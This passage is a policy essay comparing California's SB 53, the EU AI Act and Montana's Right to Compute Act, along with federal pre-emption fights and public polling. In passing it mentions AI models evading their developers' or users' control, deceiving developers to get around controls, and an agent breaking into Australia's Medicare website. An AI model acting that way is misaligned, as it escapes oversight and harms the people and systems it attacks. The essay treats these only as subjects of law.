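- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
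- by evading the control of its developer or user

The last item writes Wiener's worry into law. It covers a model that escapes its user's control even if the developer could still stop it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. It doesn't require them to be able to shut their models down fully, as an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

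It also sets a high bar for reporting. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. Under a second clause, the developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website injured nobody, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the break-in under the first clause, and could have argued that the second didn't apply.

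The main criticism of SB 53 is that companies write their own standards. A developer that promises six months of testing and does five breaks the law, while one that promises two weeks and does two complies, so companies have a reason to promise little. Defenders can reply that nobody yet knows which tests are good enough, and that a legislature that guessed might lock in bad ones. Published frameworks also let customers and journalists see which companies promise less than their rivals. This last point is a good one while some companies still want to look careful, but it would be much weaker if they all lowered their promises together.

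New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds for computing and revenue but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also puts duties on developers. A Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the Republican White House declared itself "categorically opposed".

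The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. If a company dismissed its auditor, officials couldn't fine it for breaking the accord.

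Still, the accord includes an outside audit, which California's SB 53 doesn't require. Companies can also make voluntary promises faster than legislators can pass laws, and legislators can later make those promises compulsory. But the companies that most need an auditor are the least likely to keep one unless the law requires it.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. Models already on the market when the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer of such a model must document how it works, inform companies that build on it, have a policy on copyright,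 and publish a summary of the training data.

EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California.

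Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for companies downstream, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. A model with published weights qualifies only if its licence lets people use, change and share it freely. The Commission doesn't accept licences that forbid commercial use or exclude companies with many users. A separate exemption covers free and open-source AI systems built on such models, unless somebody supplies the system for a high-risk or prohibited use, or for one that requires telling people they are dealing with AI.

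Both California and the EU use computing power as a stand-in for danger, and it is a crude one. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model that competed with leading closed models when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. As training methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed threshold. The European Commission can partly address this by designating a smaller model if its abilities justify it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

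Defenders of computing thresholds reply that the alternatives are worse in some ways. A developer knows how much computing a training run will take before it starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. A threshold also lets thousands of small developers know that the rules don't apply to them. It seems sensible to use computing power to decide which developers to examine, as long as someone can add those whose dangerous models fall below the threshold.

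### Regulating what people do with AI

Laws that regulate how AI is used avoid the problem of measuring models, because a bank that refuses loans unfairly does the same harm whether its model is small or huge. Congress took this approach in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much broader. It would have required the makers and users of systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mostly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic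 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

The usual complaint about laws on the uses of AI is that they burden people who know little about it. A dentist with six employees, for example, can't easily test whether her hiring software discriminates. The software company could test it once for all its customers, so lawmakers can reasonably make the company do most of the testing and require the dentist only to use the product as instructed. A harder problem is that some dangers, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, don't fall under any regulated use. Making such a weapon is already a crime, but only a duty on the model's developer can require someone to find out beforehand how much the model would help.

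### What Montana's Right to Compute Act requires

Montana started with the rights of people who own computers, rather than with duties on developers. Senator Daniel Zolnikov's bill passed the state senate 50 to 0 and the house 61 to 38, and became law on 16 April 2025, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). In Pluribus News's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, Adam Thierer said that a right to compute treats innovators as "innocent until proven guilty".

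Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), state and local bodies can restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources privately for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. An interest is compelling if it is "of the highest order" and the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act's examples include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres.

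American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its message, and many of those laws fail it. An ordinary business regulation usually needs only to be rationally related to a legitimate aim.

Suppose a county forbids residents to retrain image models at home because some residents have made deepfakes of their neighbours. Protecting the neighbours is a compelling interest, but the ban would probably fail because the county could punish people who distribute the deepfakes without restricting everyone else's computer use. A night-time noise limit on a data centre beside a housing estate would be much more likely to survive, particularly if the county had measured the noise and the limit allowed the machines to keep running.

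The Act protects less than its name suggests. It covers use for "lawful purposes" but doesn't specify whether a purpose remains lawful once the state has banned it. If a ban is enough to make a purpose unlawful, the right protects very little. A court would more likely ask whether the use was lawful apart from the restriction in dispute. The Act is also an ordinary statute, not part of Montana's constitution, so a later legislature can repeal or override it. The legislature based it on the constitution's guarantees of property and free expression, as the Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) record, but judges don't have to accept that reading. The right is therefore probably most useful against agencies, counties and towns. It doesn't bind Congress or private companies.

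### The shutdown duty that Montana dropped

According to several summaries, the Act also imposes a duty to keep AI that runs critical infrastructure under human control. The Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, writes that companies must create a shutdown mechanism that allows "reversion to human control within a reasonable time" and review their risks every year. LegiScan's title for the Act includes the phrase "requiring shutdowns".

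The enacted law contains no such duty, though the original bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), did. It would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI system and review that plan annually. Zolnikov, who introduced the bill, then requested a committee amendment, and the Legislature's marked-up text replaces "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy". The summaries seem to describe the bill as he introduced it. Mackinac also quotes the phrase "in public health or safety" from the test for restrictions, but legislators removed that phrase before passing the bill.

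The remaining duty is to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) has the same wording, so nobody restored the shutdown duty when the Act entered the state's code. The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan written under federal requirements also satisfies this duty. The Act sets no deadline or penalty, and doesn't require the operator to test the policy.

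A careful operator might still add an off switch, because NIST's framework recommends ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves badly. But an operator who considers that advice and rejects it may have complied with the Act.

Even this duty applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The Act does not define "consequential decision". In Colorado's 2024 law, the phrase referred to decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. If a Montana court borrowed that meaning, a system that controls a power station might not make any consequential decisions.

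The amendment also changed which compelling interests the law names. The original bill named the ability to shut AI down and return infrastructure to human control, so a county could have cited it when imposing such a rule. The final Act names only the development of a risk management policy. Its list isn't exhaustive, and a judge would surely accept safe drinking water as a compelling interest, but the county would now have to argue for it.

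### The bills that copied Montana

Ohio's bill is stricter with operators in some respects. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392*, the risk policy would have to conform to a recognised framework, whereas Montana's operators need only consider one. Ohio's bill also doesn't depend on the undefined term "consequential decision". It would restrict agencies and local governments but expressly not the legislature, which reflects the limits of such a statute. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows that a House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026. In August, the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page still showed no vote by the full House. The bill dies unless it passes before the two-year session ends this month.

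New Hampshire rejected the idea twice in 2026. A proposed constitutional amendment, which future legislatures could not simply have repealed, failed on a voice vote on 7 January, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026). An ordinary bill went to "interim study" and did not become law, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports.

The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2025) follows Montana's final text almost word for word. It even repeats Montana's reference to "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. The bill was in a House committee in January 2026, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next session if it got no further.

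Critics of these laws worry that officials can't prove a new danger until it has hurt someone. Eric Gastfriend, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Pluribus News that the idea was "deeply out of touch". Supporters reply that fraud and harassment stay illegal. Keith Ammon, who proposed the New Hampshire amendment, also feared that regulation would leave "three giant companies" in control. Both replies are reasonable where the harm is small and familiar. They are weaker for a rare disaster, because the laws require restrictions to be demonstrably necessary, and that is hardest to show without past cases.

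### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

In its testimony *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), the trade group NetChoice argued for strict scrutiny because, it said, free expression and property rights now depend on the ability to use technology. No state would need a special law to protect AI output if the First Amendment already protected everything AI produces.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

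The argument is stronger when a person is clearly trying to say something. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody campaign advertisement, choosing the target and the joke himself and using AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice. California passed a law against deceptive election content, and a federal judge blocked most of it that October because it restricted too much protected speech.

Most output falls between these cases. A rule against horror stories would interfere with people who want to read them, even if the machine has nothing to express. A rule requiring a chatbot to direct a suicidal child to human help interferes much less with what people may read, and has a far stronger justification. Mackinac reports that the sponsor of New Hampshire's bill had an AI tool testify for the bill. It makes sense to treat that testimony as the sponsor's own, since he chose to present it.

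Developers can also challenge duties to publish information under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A frontier developer could make the same argument against SB 53. Its case would probably be weaker, because a report on whether a model escaped its controls is closer to a report on faulty brakes than to an opinion about what counts as hateful.

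A right to compute adds the most to existing free speech protections when someone uses a computer for something other than speech. For example, someone who uses a model to run a greenhouse gains little from free speech law but can claim protection under Montana's right-to-compute law.

### Washington against the states

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then sought a similar result without Congress through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

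The order doesn't repeal any state's law, because a president can't do that alone, but it can make a law expensive to keep through lawsuits and lost funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws such as Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. Because Colorado retreated, the courts never settled the matter there.

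Congress has considered bills but hasn't passed one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers, and a developer's duties would depend on its size. The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

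In exchange, the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the people who use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive.

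The difference between a federal ceiling and a federal floor is simple when state and federal laws vary in only one respect. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a ceiling would stop a state from requiring reports within 24 hours, while a floor would allow it. But if the state required reports within 24 hours only when someone had died, and federal law covered any serious break-in, the state law would have a shorter deadline and the federal law would be broader. Someone would then have to decide which law protects people more.

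Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules cost small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do it. These requirements conflict, and a small website could struggle to meet both. The argument has less force for laws on frontier AI, because a company that can afford 10²⁶ calculations can also afford to file paperwork in two states.

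CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that it attributes to faster adoption of AI, so that part depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

Fiefia, who was on the same panel, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to handle matters such as fraud and deepfakes. He called three years "a lifetime in AI". His division of labour seems sensible, but it depends on Congress passing legislation, and none of the three panellists was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

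Vote counts explain some of their doubt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Lau and colleagues add that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't endorsed her changes.

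### A nurse, a water plant and a frontier company

The approaches are easiest to compare case by case. The table covers the EU's AI Act, Montana's Right to Compute Act and California's SB 53. Other laws, such as those on fraud or drinking water, also apply.

| | EU | Montana | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist adapts an open-weight model at home | exempt as personal use | protected from most state and local restrictions | not covered |
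| A utility lets a learning system run its water plant | probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | perhaps a risk management policy | not covered |
| A company trains a frontier model | tests, risk reduction and incident reports | no duties as a developer | published framework and incident reports |

The hobbyist could be the retired nurse who trained her model to stop refusing questions about her medicines. The EU's duties on people who use AI systems don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity. She also doesn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model, because the Commission's guidelines generally require the person modifying a model to use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If that took 10²⁵ calculations and her computer performs 10¹⁴ a second, she would need

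(⅓ × 10²⁵) ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or more than 1,000 years. None of the three laws forbids her to remove the safeguards. Only Montana's also protects her from officials who might want to forbid it later, though it wouldn't help if the model's developer objected under its licence.

Someone who shares a model has more legal duties to consider than someone who only uses it privately. Publishing it free under an open licence would still carry few duties in Europe, but selling it as a medical adviser could make it a medical device, which would have to be tested as one. The law is therefore stricter about what people sell than about what they do alone, roughly as Mill would have wanted.

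A water utility might use a learning system to set its chlorine dose. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water. This system probably qualifies, because too little chlorine can make people ill. However, the Act's preamble describes safety components as parts that a plant could run without, and the plant may need this system to run. If the system does qualify, both its maker and the utility will have duties of human oversight.

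In Montana, the plant counts as critical infrastructure because the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) include water treatment facilities. It is unclear whether the chlorine system makes consequential decisions. If it does, the utility must write a policy, possibly after the system is already in use. If the utility were privately owned, it could use the Right to Compute Act to challenge a county requirement for manual controls.

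The discarded bill would have served the town better. Suppose the utility's tanks hold eight hours of clean water, and its staff would need twelve hours to take over the plant by hand. Switching off the system would leave the town without clean water for four hours. An annual test would reveal this before an emergency, when the utility could still buy a bigger tank or retrain its staff, but a written policy that nobody tests might not. Requiring the test barely limits anyone's freedom to compute, so it is hard to see why supporters of that freedom should object.

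SB 53 wouldn't help the town either, because it regulates companies that train frontier models and not utilities.

The frontier company has the most duties, though none of the three laws requires it to get a licence before training or releasing a model. If it earns $50 billion a year, the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion for breaking the rules. California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of its revenue. That smaller fine would hardly matter by itself, but the company might care more about the publicity or what its employees could report.

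Montana's Act places no duties on the company as a developer. But the state could probably pass a law like SB 53 without repealing the right to compute, since a duty to publish a safety framework barely restricts anyone's use of a computer. A ban on training above some threshold would be harder to justify, because the state would have to show that no milder measure would be enough. The Californian and Montanan approaches are therefore compatible, though their supporters often treat them as opposites.

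### What citizens want

Surveys mostly show that people want more regulation. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, report from a survey in six countries that citizens don't favour deregulation or letting AI innovation go unchecked. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults worried more that their government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% of Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

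By November 2026 this seems to have affected votes. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll doesn't show what those voters wanted done, and a voter angry about a noisy data centre may have no opinion about frontier models.

These results are evidence against the claim that the public wants AI left alone, but much weaker evidence against a right to compute. "Regulation" could mean audits of OpenAI or inspections of home computers, and people who want the first may oppose the second. Majorities also sometimes want to restrict things that individuals have a right to do, so a poll can't settle how far the right should go. Pollsters would learn more by describing the nurse, the water plant and the frontier company separately, and asking what each should have to do.
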